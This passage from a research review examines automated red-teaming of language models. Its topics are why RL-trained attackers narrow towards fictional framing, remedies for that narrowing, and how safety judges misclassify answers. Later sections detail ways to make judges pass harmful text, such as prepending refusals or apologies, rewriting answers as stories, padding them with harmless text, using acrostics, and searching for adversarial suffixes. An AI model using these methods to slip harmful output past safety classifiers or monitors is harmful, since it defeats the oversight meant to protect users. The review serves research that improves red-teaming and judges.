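Over the same period, the successful attacks shifted towards hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments. Its share of successes rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, while the share for requests to produce the content in another format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53% to 16%. At the last update, however, hypothetical framing made up 79% of run 1's successes but only 32% of run 3's, where invented backstories were almost as common. These labels are approximate because a model assigned them by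 comparing each attack with seven short descriptions.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' thrillers would also count as hypothetical framing, although their attacker faced a different target and judge. Both studies trained the same base model, whose existing tendencies may have contributed to this convergence. But hypothetical framing accounted for none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes in Tava's study, so training must have caused much of it.

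The close agreement between the three final values is less impressive than it looks. Tava saw that all three intervals had fallen below 0.75 at update 22 and then decided to stop training, partly because of the budget. Stopping at a favourable moment makes the final intervals look more certain than they are. Tava drew fresh attacks for the last check, but 47% to 74% of them were identical to attacks from the previous check. All three runs also used the same 26 test requests.

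### Fixing the target or slowing the attacker

The first study used only one training procedure, so it could not show what caused the narrowing. In the second, Tava ran three versions of the procedure once each, all from the same starting point. One version trained the attacker and the target together, as in the first study. Another kept the target fixed. The third trained both but halved the attacker's learning rate.

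| | Target also trains | Target fixed | Target also trains, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Share of attacks that succeed after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Share of attacks that succeed after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Attacks became less varied sooner when the target was fixed, but by the end they were about equally narrow whether or not the target also trained. Attacks on different requests, which ADR does not compare with each other, also became more alike in all three versions. With a fixed target, the average distance between them fell from 0.232 to 0.124. In the last four updates, 80% to 92% of the fixed-target attacker's training attacks opened with the same four words.

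Tava concludes that training the target delays the narrowing by about six updates, but the earlier runs make that figure doubtful. In those runs, which used the same procedure and also trained the target, ADR first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11. With a fixed target, it did so at update 10, which is hardly earlier. The ADR values at update 12 give better support for some delay. They were 0.70, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.89 for the four attackers whose targets also trained, compared with 0.50 for the attacker with a fixed target.

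After 12 updates, the attacker trained at half the learning rate had kept more variety but had also learned much less. Tava therefore compared the attackers at similar levels of success. In runs where the target also trained, average ADR when between 40% and 50% of attacks succeeded was 0.75 with the halved learning rate and 0.93 with the full one. Slower training thus delayed the narrowing but did not produce a more varied attacker at the same level of success. Each average rests on at most four measurements.

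Chance has a large influence on runs like these. The versions with a fixed target and a training target were identical until the target's first update, which came after the attacker's second update, yet by then their ADR already differed by 0.16. Tava's intervals reflect differences between requests. Because each version was run only once, they don't measure how much the result would change with another random seed.

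### Six possible causes

Tava used detailed records of every update to assess six possible causes of the narrowing:

- the way the procedure picks attacks for each update
- the size of the updates
- the diversity measure itself
- the target's adaptation
- a lasting difference in success between kinds of attack
- a reward that reinforces whatever has just succeeded

Only the ADR comparisons up to update 12 were originally planned. The rest of the analysis is exploratory and is not corrected for the number of comparisons.

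The random selection of attacks for each update is the easiest cause to rule out. Each update used at most 512 attacks, drawn at random from the roughly 1,170 to 1,490 with a nonzero advantage. The selected attacks were almost exactly as spread out as all the valid attacks on the same requests, with a ratio of spreads between 0.98 and 1.01, so the draw didn't narrow the attacker's output by favouring similar attacks.

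Very large updates could also push an attacker into a narrow range of attacks. In the run with a fixed target, the average KL distance from the starting model jumped to 2,562 at the second update, though it stayed below 3 in most updates. The attacker with the halved learning rate had no such jumps and still lost about 30% of its spread, so large updates cannot be the main cause. But they may have contributed to the early narrowing in the fixed-target run, which makes it harder to attribute that narrowing to the target.

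The adjustment for attack length showed that part of the fall in measured diversity comes from the measure itself. But most of the attacks came to share a single opening, which is harder to dismiss as an artefact. Tava used only one embedding model in both studies, and testing a second would show how much the result depends on it.

#### Does the target's adaptation drive the narrowing?

An attacker may narrow because its target learns to refuse one kind of attack after another, leaving fewer that work. But narrowing also happens against a fixed target, so it doesn't require the target to learn. The target was also trained only lightly, with about 12 small steps per update, and the attacker stayed ahead of it. In the last four updates, 57% to 65% of attacks still succeeded against the current target. A target that learned faster might have a different effect, perhaps forcing the attacker to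 keep changing strategy. That would fit the self-play research in which an attacker trained alongside its target used more tactics than one trained alone.

#### Do some attacks keep working better than others?

For each new attack, Tava looked up the most similar attack on the same request from the previous update. The new attack was more likely to succeed if the earlier one had. Over updates 2 to 12, the difference was 13.3 percentage points when the target also trained, 13.5 with a fixed target and 13.8 with the halved learning rate, each based on more than 16,000 attacks. The difference does not simply reflect some requests being easier than others, because the comparison stays within each request.

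The advantage was about the same just after the target's updates as between them. Attacks with the most common opening also had a success rate 5 to 16 points higher than the rest. Rewarding an attacker for success therefore pushes it in a fairly stable direction.

It is not known why these attacks do better than others. The target may be especially weak against fiction, or the attacker may have become more skilled at its most frequent kind of attack from practice. The judge may also count too many answers to certain framings as harmful, in which case the attacker has partly learned the judge's mistakes. Tava used one judge, and no person checked its verdicts. A human audit or a second judge would show whether the judge is responsible, and trying the same attacks on another target would show whether the weakness is specific to Phi-4-mini.

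#### Does the reward reinforce the narrowing?

At all 72 updates across the first study's three runs, the successful attacks were more similar to one another than attacks in the full set were. A random selection would on average be as varied as the full set. Hypothetical framing made up 7% to 8% of all attacks in the first three updates but 11% to 18% of the successful ones. Training on success thus pulled the attacker towards a narrower set of attacks from the start, although the 72 updates come from only three runs and so amount to far fewer than 72 independent tests.

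Groups with a single success, which received an advantage of +3.87, supplied 45% to 66% of all the positive advantage in the first three updates. They supplied less than 8% in the last three, yet the attacks were still narrowing. A few lucky successes may have set the early direction, but they cannot explain all of the narrowing.

The advantages also changed as more attacks used the common opening. When the target trained at the full learning rate, attacks with that opening had a positive average advantage from update 9 to update 14. From update 17, their average was close to zero while attacks with other openings averaged between −0.12 and −0.18, so training was mainly suppressing the alternatives. This is expected from GRPO's formula, because once most of a group uses the same opening, the group mean is close to that opening's success rate, and less successful alternatives fall below it.

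Tava proposes a combination of the last two causes, in which some attacks work better and the reward keeps making them more common. The least supported step is the one from a high advantage to more attacks of the same kind. Tava did not measure whether each update made particular successful attacks more likely. As an indirect check, Tava tested whether strategies over-represented among the successes became more common at the next update. In the first study's three runs, the correlation was close to zero (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). In the second study it was higher, between 0.30 and 0.65, but each version had only one run.

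These labels cover broad families of attack, so they could miss a shift towards one opening within a family. A more direct test would be to reward variety as well as success and see whether the attacks stay varied at the same level of success. Tava rewarded only success in every run.

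## What restores variety, and what does a narrow attacker miss?

Developers train targets to resist the attacks that automated attackers find, so a narrow attacker can leave a target exposed to all other attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a small target model, Qwen2.5-7B, in alternation with an attacker, switching every ten updates. They then evaluated the target on four existing test sets. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), so lower is safer.

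| Test set | Before training | After training with a 7B attacker | After training with a 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |

Training removed more than 90% of the successful attacks on WildGuardTest but less than 40% of those on DAN, a collection of older jailbreaks that people wrote and shared online. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the attacker's narrowness explains the gap. It had learned to present almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel, and a target trained mostly on such requests may learn to refuse few other kinds. Using the larger attacker also made hardly any difference on DAN, as one would expect if it was only better at writing requests of this same kind.

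The high DAN figure has other possible explanations. Each test set has its own judge, and a judge with many false positives would keep the figure high however safe the target became. The DAN prompts may also be unusually hard for a small model to resist. A rival method, AdvGame, got the same base model down to 10.3% on DAN, so a much lower score is possible, but AdvGame used a different training algorithm as well as different attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured variety only in attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1. They did not train a second target against a more varied attacker, a comparison that would decide between these explanations.

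A narrow attacker can also mislead testers about which model is weakest and which strategies work best against it. Song and colleagues sent the same attacks to several leading models and labelled the strategies in the successful ones. The most common strategy was fictional framing for GPT-5-mini, and requests for step-by-step instructions for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ten most common strategies made up only 47% to 55% of the total for each model. Fictional framing is just one of those ten, so a tester whose attacker used nothing else would miss well over half of the successful strategies, and might overestimate how weak GPT-5-mini is relative to the other two.

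### What do people find that automation misses?

The evidence on this is thin. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual success rates on the same challenges. Automated approaches did better on most of them, especially those that called for systematic exploration or pattern matching. People sometimes did better on challenges that needed creative reasoning or a new approach. These results fit the idea that automated attackers exploit known strategies thoroughly but invent few of their own. Success rates cannot confirm it, though, because two teams that each break 60% of the challenges may have found the same weaknesses or different ones.

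Even the success rates of human and automated red teaming are hard to compare. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on defended models, points out that open competitions attract many beginners and spammers, so the average entrant's results understate how well human red teaming works. Automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts, so they look inefficient per attempt even when they are faster or find more. Counting the distinct weaknesses each finds for the same money would be more informative.

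In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 of 15 professional red teamers had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the tools available to them. Their distrust is not evidence of what the tools miss. The DAN result comes a little closer to such evidence, since human-written prompts still worked on about a quarter of attempts against a target hardened by an automated attacker.

### Making the wording more random

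The simplest remedy is to make the attacker's word choice less predictable. Hong and colleagues tried this in 2024 by raising the sampling temperature, which gives unlikely words a better chance of being chosen. Even at a temperature of 2.0, their attacker was much less varied than one trained at 0.7 with a reward for novelty. An entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for keeping many next words likely, helped only slightly.

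Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two newer versions. The first added an entropy bonus to the first five tokens of each attack, where the strategy usually appears. The bonus switched on when entropy fell below a set level and grew when the attacker was doing badly. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), instead estimates whether reinforcing each token would raise or lower entropy, then reweights the tokens so that the two effects cancel. Training was otherwise identical for the three attackers.

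| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance within each request | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus increased variety modestly but lowered success by about ten points, and it was hard to tune. Raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker incoherent. OPEFO kept entropy stable, but the thrillers and crime novels remained.

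Entropy is a poor measure of variety in strategy because it measures variety in word choice. A random choice among eight equally likely ways to open a thriller has three bits of entropy, the same as a choice among eight equally likely strategies. The entropy bonus did produce some attacks framed as documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but Bullwinkel and colleagues regard these as the same strategy, which is to place a harmful request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. If strategies were classified more finely, the same attacks would look like a larger improvement.

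### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues mainly proposed rewarding the attacker directly for writing something new. They kept every attack from the training run and scored each new one on how little it resembled the earlier ones, both in shared word sequences and in embeddings. The reward for an attack therefore fell each time the attacker repeated it. Against two instruction-following models, this attacker drew more toxic replies than one trained with plain reinforcement learning, and its attacks were more varied.

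It also found 196 prompts that drew "toxic" replies from Llama 2, a model trained to avoid them. Some of these successes are doubtful. In one published example, the classifier gave a 94% probability of toxicity to a polite reply explaining that a language model cannot become a doctor.

A novelty reward can encourage useless attacks. Suppose an attack earns 1 for success plus λ times a novelty score between 0 and 1. A familiar attack that works has a novelty score of 0.2, and a strange one that fails has 0.9. With λ = 1, the working attack earns 1.2 and the failed one earns 0.9. With λ = 1.5, they earn 1.3 and 1.35, so the attacker gets a higher reward for the failed attack. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty weight needs tuning and that the right value can depend on the model and the task.

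Careful tuning may not be enough with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attack relative to others on the same request. If every attack in a group fails, their rewards differ only in novelty, B, and each attack's advantage is

A = (λB − λ · mean of B) / (λ · standard deviation of B)

Because the λ cancels, even a tiny novelty weight has its full effect, and the attacker learns to vary its attacks without learning to make them succeed. This will happen in many early groups when the target is well defended.

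Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, added a diversity reward to GRPO, with mixed results. In one setting, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on the kinds of harm it had trained on but more often on new ones, and its successful attacks were more varied than the untrained model's. In the setting that had worked best without the reward, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. The two settings differed in target, judge and length of training. The researchers could not explain the collapse but suggest that further tuning might prevent it.

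This reward's design may be part of the problem. It compared each attack with a fixed set written by the untrained model, not with the attacker's other recent attacks. An attacker could therefore satisfy it by repeating a single attack that was unlike anything in the fixed set. In the successful run the attacks did spread out, but Padmakumar and colleagues read them and could not identify any features that the diversity reward had added.

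### Choosing the goals separately

Beutel and colleagues first used a language model to produce a long list of goals, each with an example attack and a yes-or-no question for judging success, such as whether a reply urges the user to exercise daily. They then trained the attacker to achieve whichever goal it received, and rewarded it more for staying close to that goal's example. Because the examples differed, this reward discouraged using the same attack for every goal.

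The attacks still resembled one another in style, so Beutel and colleagues let the attacker make several attempts in a row at each goal. They showed it its earlier attempts and gave it a higher reward if the next one was different. In the last version, they removed the goal from the embeddings before measuring that difference. The table shows the results against GPT-4 Turbo, with a moderation classifier as judge.

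| Attacker | Success rate | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained to attack, one example | 1% | 0.67 |
| Reward from the classifier only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Assigned goals and examples | 89% | 0.31 |
| Assigned goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 0.38 |
| Assigned goals, repeated attempts, reward for style | 79% | 0.48 |

Each step increased variety but lowered the success rate somewhat, although results varied a good deal between training runs. The attackers also largely ignored their assigned goals. When Beutel and colleagues scored the attacks on the goal's own question instead, the single-attempt version succeeded 15% of the time and the repeated-attempt versions 3%. The training reward had averaged the classifier's score with the answer to the goal's question, so an attacker could get half the reward without pursuing the goal.

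The method worked better for prompt injection, where the goal's question was the only measure of success. There the repeated-attempt attacker with the style reward succeeded 35% of the time and had an overall diversity of 0.20, compared with 0.23 for the model before training.

Padmakumar and colleagues extended the division of labour to strategies. For each broad goal, a large model proposed 100 specific examples and 20 ways to disguise the request, and every training prompt included one of each. Without any diversity reward, the best attackers' successful attacks were only slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly suggest varying the attacker's instructions during training, but did not test this. Because the variety comes from the large model's lists, the attacker may never try a strategy that isn't on them.

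### Retraining the target so that old attacks stop working

Another approach leaves the attacker's reward alone and changes the target. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, started with a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a training method that should already produce variety. Most reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever earns the most. A GFlowNet instead aims to write each prompt x with a probability proportional to

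p_ref(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

where p_ref is the probability under the original model, r is the average reward and β controls how strongly reward matters. Two equally natural prompts with the same reward should therefore stay equally likely. In practice, the attacker found one easy area and stayed there. The three sample prompts that Yun and colleagues print are all about finding out where someone lives.

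Active Attacks divides the attacker's training into rounds. At the end of each round, the target trains to refuse the successful prompts collected so far, so they no longer earn reward. The attacker then restarts from its original weights. Variety rose from round to round and levelled off after about five rounds. Retraining the target added about 6% to the training time.

Yun and colleagues then tested each attacker on the target trained against the other. The target trained on the plain GFlowNet's prompts still gave harmful answers to 31.28% of the Active Attacks prompts, while the target trained on Active Attacks prompts did so for only 0.07% of the plain GFlowNet's. The first figure shows how vulnerable a target can remain after training on a narrow set of prompts. It is more informative than the more than 400-fold gain that Yun and colleagues report, because a ratio with a denominator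 so close to zero means little.

The prompts also helped to train larger models. Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 prompts by attacking a model with 1.5 billion parameters and used them to train Llama 3.3 70B, which then resisted 99.3% of the test attacks. When trained on the plain GFlowNet's prompts instead, it resisted only 70.5%. In this case, the narrow trained attacker was no more useful for defence than an untrained one shown five examples, whose prompts raised resistance to 71.8%.

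These comparisons probably make Active Attacks look better than it is. The test attacks came from the same methods that had supplied the training prompts, including Active Attacks itself, and the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, rewarded the attackers and scored the final results. The attacks also vary mainly in what they ask for. The attackers were free to request anything, and Yun and colleagues measured their range by the kinds of harm they covered, because embedding distance had stayed high even when the prompts were concentrated in a few categories. A target trained this way might refuse harmful requests on many more topics but still comply when a request is disguised in a new way.

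Retraining the target did not prevent narrowing in Tava's experiments, where the target was trained only lightly and the attacker was not reset between updates. Active Attacks trains the target on all successful prompts so far and resets the attacker. The main comparison doesn't separate these two changes, so it is unclear how much the reset matters.

### Rewarding variety only in attacks that work

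Beutel and colleagues multiplied their rewards instead of adding them. In the earlier example, the strange attack that fails then earns 0 × 0.9 = 0, and more novelty would not raise its reward. Song and colleagues' method, CoFiBreak, has a stricter rule. A judge scores the target's final answer from 0 to 1, and only attacks that score above 0.45 can compete for a diversity reward. All others are rewarded for effectiveness alone.

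CoFiBreak gives attacks that pass this gate two rewards for variety. The first is higher for strategies that are rare in the group. A model labels the strategies in each turn of the conversation from a list of seven. If 90% of the group's strategy labels are role play and 10% are logical arguments, the main part of the reward is 0.11 (−ln 0.9) for an attack that uses only role play and 2.30 (−ln 0.1) for one that uses only logical arguments. The second reward is for wording and framing that differ from the rest of the group and from earlier attacks, measured on embeddings with the request removed.

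Song and colleagues trained the attacker, CoFiBreak, against Llama 3.1 8B and replayed its attacks on stronger models. They compared equal numbers of successful attacks and counted the strategies in them using a separate catalogue of 397. CoFiBreak used more strategies than SEMA, the strongest baseline: 1.9 times as many on GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

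To test the gate, they varied its threshold on 30 HarmBench requests with five attacks each.

| Threshold | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | Diversity within each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gate) | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |
| 0.3 | 62.7% | 93.3% | 0.270 |
| 0.45 | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
| 0.6 | 56.7% | 86.7% | 0.268 |

Removing the gate produced the most varied attacks and by far the fewest successes, as one would expect if the attacker was collecting novelty rewards for useless attacks. Each ASR@1 figure is based on only 150 attacks, so the differences among the other three thresholds could easily be due to chance. The weight on diversity still matters with a gate in place. When Song and colleagues roughly doubled it, ASR@5 fell to 73.3%.

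More variety did not reliably make attacks work on new targets. Against Claude Opus 4.6, CoFiBreak succeeded on 71.0% of AdvBench requests within ten attempts, compared with 24.4% for SEMA, which is much less varied. Against GPT-5-mini, SEMA did better, with 26.9% to CoFiBreak's 20.0%. TROJail, the most varied of the baselines, succeeded on only 11.0% of requests against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.3% against GPT-5-mini.

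CoFiBreak's attacks may also be less varied than the scores suggest. Song and colleagues print four complete conversations that succeeded against four different models. All four begin with "I'm writing", followed by a story, an essay or a research paper, and all four later include a turn that starts "Now that we've". They look much like one script applied to different requests, though four chosen examples are weak evidence about thousands of attacks.

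When the target is hard to break, the gate can remove the incentive to explore just when exploring would help most, because CoFiBreak gives no diversity reward if fewer than two attacks in a group pass. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) instead starts by rewarding its attacker for being varied and staying on the assigned request, whether or not the attack works, because strict rewards at the start tend to trap it in a narrow range. In Song and colleagues' tests on AdvBench, that attacker was only slightly more varied than SEMA (0.193 against 0.174) and succeeded far less often. The two differ in many other ways, though, so this is weak evidence against exploring first.

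The gate also relies on a judge, GPT-4.1-mini. If the judge mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, the attack passes and can earn extra reward for fooling the judge in an unusual way. Song and colleagues swapped in another scoring method, StrongREJECT, and got similar success and diversity. So CoFiBreak doesn't depend on one particular judge, but the swap could not reveal mistakes that both judges make.

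## Why do judges call harmless answers harmful, and harmful answers harmless?

Gao compared four judges on the same 596 answers, 45% of which people had marked as harmful. Attack success rates (ASR) based on the judges' verdicts would have ranged from 3% to 53%.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmless answers flagged (of 326) | Harmful answers missed (of 270) | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
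| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52 | 7 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 41 | 95 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 3 | 223 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 2 | 254 | 3% |

Precision and recall are Gao's figures, and the other columns follow from them. Phi-3.5-mini correctly flagged 175 answers with a recall of 0.648, so about 175 / 0.648, or 270, of the answers were harmful. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, give the same share of 45% for HarmBench's human-labelled answers. The rate a judge reports is then

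real rate × recall / precision

which for the classifier is 0.453 × 0.974 / 0.835, or 0.53.

Most of the classifier's errors are harmless answers it flags as harmful, while the general models mostly err by missing harmful answers. Phi-3.5-mini wrongly flags fewer answers than the classifier, but it has the lowest precision of the four judges because it also catches far fewer harmful answers.

Gao tested only small open models as general judges, did not tune their instructions and used a single dataset. HarmBench's developers built that dataset to validate the classifier that did best in Gao's test. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) ran the classifier on 100 answers, half of them harmful, from a collection that partly overlaps with that dataset. The classifier missed 12% of the harmful answers and flagged 22% of the harmless ones, compared with 3% and 16% in Gao's test.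 Using 6,642 human labels, Schwinn and colleagues also found that judges become less accurate when the attack, the target or the kind of request changes.

Newer small models have similar trouble. Davis and colleagues asked three of them whether answers complied with harmful requests. Of the answers that people had marked as giving real help, Qwen 3.5 9B missed 74%, Ministral 3 8B missed 82% and Gemma 4 12B missed 30%. When the same models judged I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, its reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88%. Each judge was part of a separate run of the attack, so they did not all score the same answers, but a reader comparing published rates would face the same problem.

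### Alarming subjects

A judge can mistake an answer that discusses a harmful subject for one that fulfills a harmful request. For example, if a user asks for a fake restaurant review, the target model might explain how restaurants get fake reviews taken down. The judge might call this answer harmful because it stays on the subject and doesn't refuse, even though it doesn't include a fake review.

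Davis and colleagues report a case in which the request was about secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's hacked devices, and the answer explained how to investigate a break-in to one's own cryptocurrency wallet. A general model counted this as a successful attack. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked for an insulting tweet about a group of women. The target wrote one arguing against stereotypes, but the judge still called it harmful. These examples don't show how often judges make this kind of error.

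If judges rely on vocabulary, they should do worse on harm that sounds ordinary. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that general models are better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Bad investment advice can use the same words as good advice. The study used no human labels and measured how consistent the judges were with themselves and one another, so its results don't show how many verdicts were wrong.

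Vocabulary does not explain every false positive. In Davis and colleagues' test, Gemma 4 12B called 38% of generic refusals compliant, although they hardly mention the harmful subject. The other two models flagged at most 3%. Gemma flagged none of the incoherent answers, so it wasn't simply reacting to the request either. Trained classifiers can make the same mistake. According to a human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the classifier WildGuard labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant answers as refusals.

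Researchers have measured the causes of false positives less well than those of false negatives. In most experiments on judges, they take answers known to be harmful, change something superficial, and count how many the judge then misses.

### Refusals and apologies

Gao took the harmful answers that each judge had correctly flagged and put a refusal sentence in front of them, leaving the harmful text unchanged. Phi-3.5-mini then changed its verdict to harmless on 39% of the answers it had flagged, compared with 83% for Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for Qwen2.5-3B. The classifier changed its verdict on only one answer (0.4%). If Phi-3.5-mini still missed the answers it had missed before, its recall would fall from 65% to about 40%.

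Two people read 80 of the answers whose verdicts had flipped because of this or other harmless additions. They disagreed on whether five were still harmful, but a second look confirmed that all 80 were. In two of those five, the opening refusal had misled one of the readers too.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 general models two copies of the same answer, one beginning with an apology for being unable to respond, and asked which was safer. The models could call a tie, which was always the right answer. The table shows how far the apologetic copy's share of wins exceeded its share of losses for some of these judges.

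| Judge | Apologetic copy's wins minus losses (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 |
| GPT-4o | +83 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 |
| Command R Plus | −2 |
| Command R | −49 |

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that judges learn to associate apologies with safe answers because models often apologise when they refuse an unsafe request. Command R rates answers less favourably when they contain apologies, which shows that the association can also be negative.

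The effect was smaller when the two answers came from different models, as they would in a real comparison. In that case, adding an apology to all of one model's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 points. These judges chose between two answers instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, so the figures don't translate directly into a change in attack success rate (ASR).

The usual check on a judge, how often it agrees with people, would not have revealed the problem. The judges agreed with human raters on 62% to 71% of comparisons. Larger models generally agreed more often than smaller ones but were not reliably better at ignoring the apology. When most safe answers in a set begin with an apology, a judge can agree with people just by looking for apologies.

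A refusal or moral reminder at the end of a harmful answer can also lead a judge to call it harmless. Zhu and colleagues give two examples. One answer fulfilled the request and then declined to help with it. The other was an insulting reply to a proud parent's social-media post, followed by a reminder that bullying is wrong.

### Stories, lessons and polite additions

Gao tried three other harmless additions, again without changing the harmful text. The table shows the share of correct "harmful" verdicts that each addition flipped, with the refusal sentence included for comparison.

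| Judge | Refusal sentence | Polite text before and after | Educational framing | Fictional framing | At least one of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 18% | 31% | 41% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 47% | 60% | 60% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% | 69% | 81% | 56% | 100% |

The figures for the two Qwen models are rough because they had initially flagged only 47 and 16 answers correctly. But all three general models reversed their verdicts on more than half of the answers they had correctly flagged, compared with about one in 30 for the classifier.

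The classifier was not resistant to an attacker with access to its weights, which anyone can download. Gao used them to search for text that would change the verdict when added to a harmful answer. The search succeeded on 21 of 30 answers that the classifier had confidently flagged, or 70% (95% interval 54–86%). Gao gave the search a small budget and expects a larger one to succeed more often.

The classifier also has trouble when the whole answer is written as a story. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 answers in the style of a story, a news report or a list of bullet points. New human labels agreed with the old ones on at least 99% of the answers, so the rewriting hardly changed which answers were harmful. In a separate test, they added harmless text to the original answers. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each of four classifiers missed.

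| Classifier | Original | News style | Story style | Long harmless text after | Harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 24% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 52% | 70% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 4% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure is based on 50 harmful answers, so two points is a single answer. The story style used by Eiras and colleagues changed the wording throughout and tripled the HarmBench classifier's misses. Gao's fictional framing, which only added text around the harmful content, barely affected the classifier. The classifier apparently still recognises harmful text that follows a fictional introduction, but does so less well when the text is rewritten as a story.

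Tava's attackers may have drifted towards hypothetical framing because their judge, the HarmBench classifier, counted too many such answers as harmful. However, when ordinary answers were rewritten as stories, the classifier flagged fewer of the harmless ones (14%, down from 22%) and missed more of the harmful ones. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a rewritten answer may differ from a target's reply to a fictional request.

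Small general models seem to treat fiction as a sign that the target avoided the request. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had judges label each answer as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. Bin Safi instructed them to judge an answer's substance and ignore its form, but listed retreating into fiction without harmful detail as a kind of evasion. In one set, the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 26 answers to fictionally framed requests as compliant. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labelled none of the 26 as compliant, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B labelled only two that way. gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before giving its verdict, labelled all 26 as compliant.

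Bin Safi suggests that the weaker judges mistook the answers' fictional style for evasion as the instructions described it, but did not test this by changing the instructions. Gao's judges missed harmful text in fictional framing when they could only answer yes or no, so the error can occur without an "evasion" label, though the label may make the error worse.

### Length and format

Adding harmless passages to a harmful answer can mislead a judge, but length alone has little effect. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had answers reworded at greater length with the same meaning, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. Eiras and colleagues tested four classifiers on answers with added harmless passages, which made the harmful part a smaller share of each answer. As the added text grew longer, the HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 12% to 94%. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the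 original answers, called all 100 answers harmless once they ended in a long harmless passage.

ShieldGemma missed fewer harmful answers when harmless text was added only at the end (28%, down from 50%), but far more when it was added at both ends. Developers therefore can't assume that a change that misleads one judge will mislead another, or even shift its verdicts in the same direction.

The effect of format also varies. Rewriting answers as bullet points changed each classifier's misses by at most one answer in 50, but unusual formats are much harder to judge. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges on answers in Chinese, including acrostics, where the first characters of the lines spell out a message. The judges caught between 0.7% and 14% of the unsafe acrostics. Acrostics were also one of the two formats in which the target models gave unsafe answers most often.

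### Unclear or ignored instructions

General-purpose models used as judges need a definition of harm, and their verdicts can change with its wording. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the grading instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 12 defined a harmful answer as one with specific, usable information for carrying out the harmful act. Zhang had the judge assess each claim separately in some versions and the answer as a whole in others, and gave it the role of an expert in half of them.

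The judge then scored six targets' answers to 400 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's share of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the instructions. Most of the variation came from small differences in phrasing. Across three versions of the instructions with the same structure and role, a single target's rate still varied by up to 20.1 percentage points. The table shows how much each target's rate varied.

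| Target | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under all 12 versions, but the order of the middle-ranked targets often changed. Zhang had no human labels, so the study cannot show which instructions gave the most accurate results.

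The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 for any other kind of request and none for harassment. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the collection, so they alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. The average across all six targets moved by about 12. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how closely an answer must match a protected text to count as harmful, and less about cases such as cybercrime.

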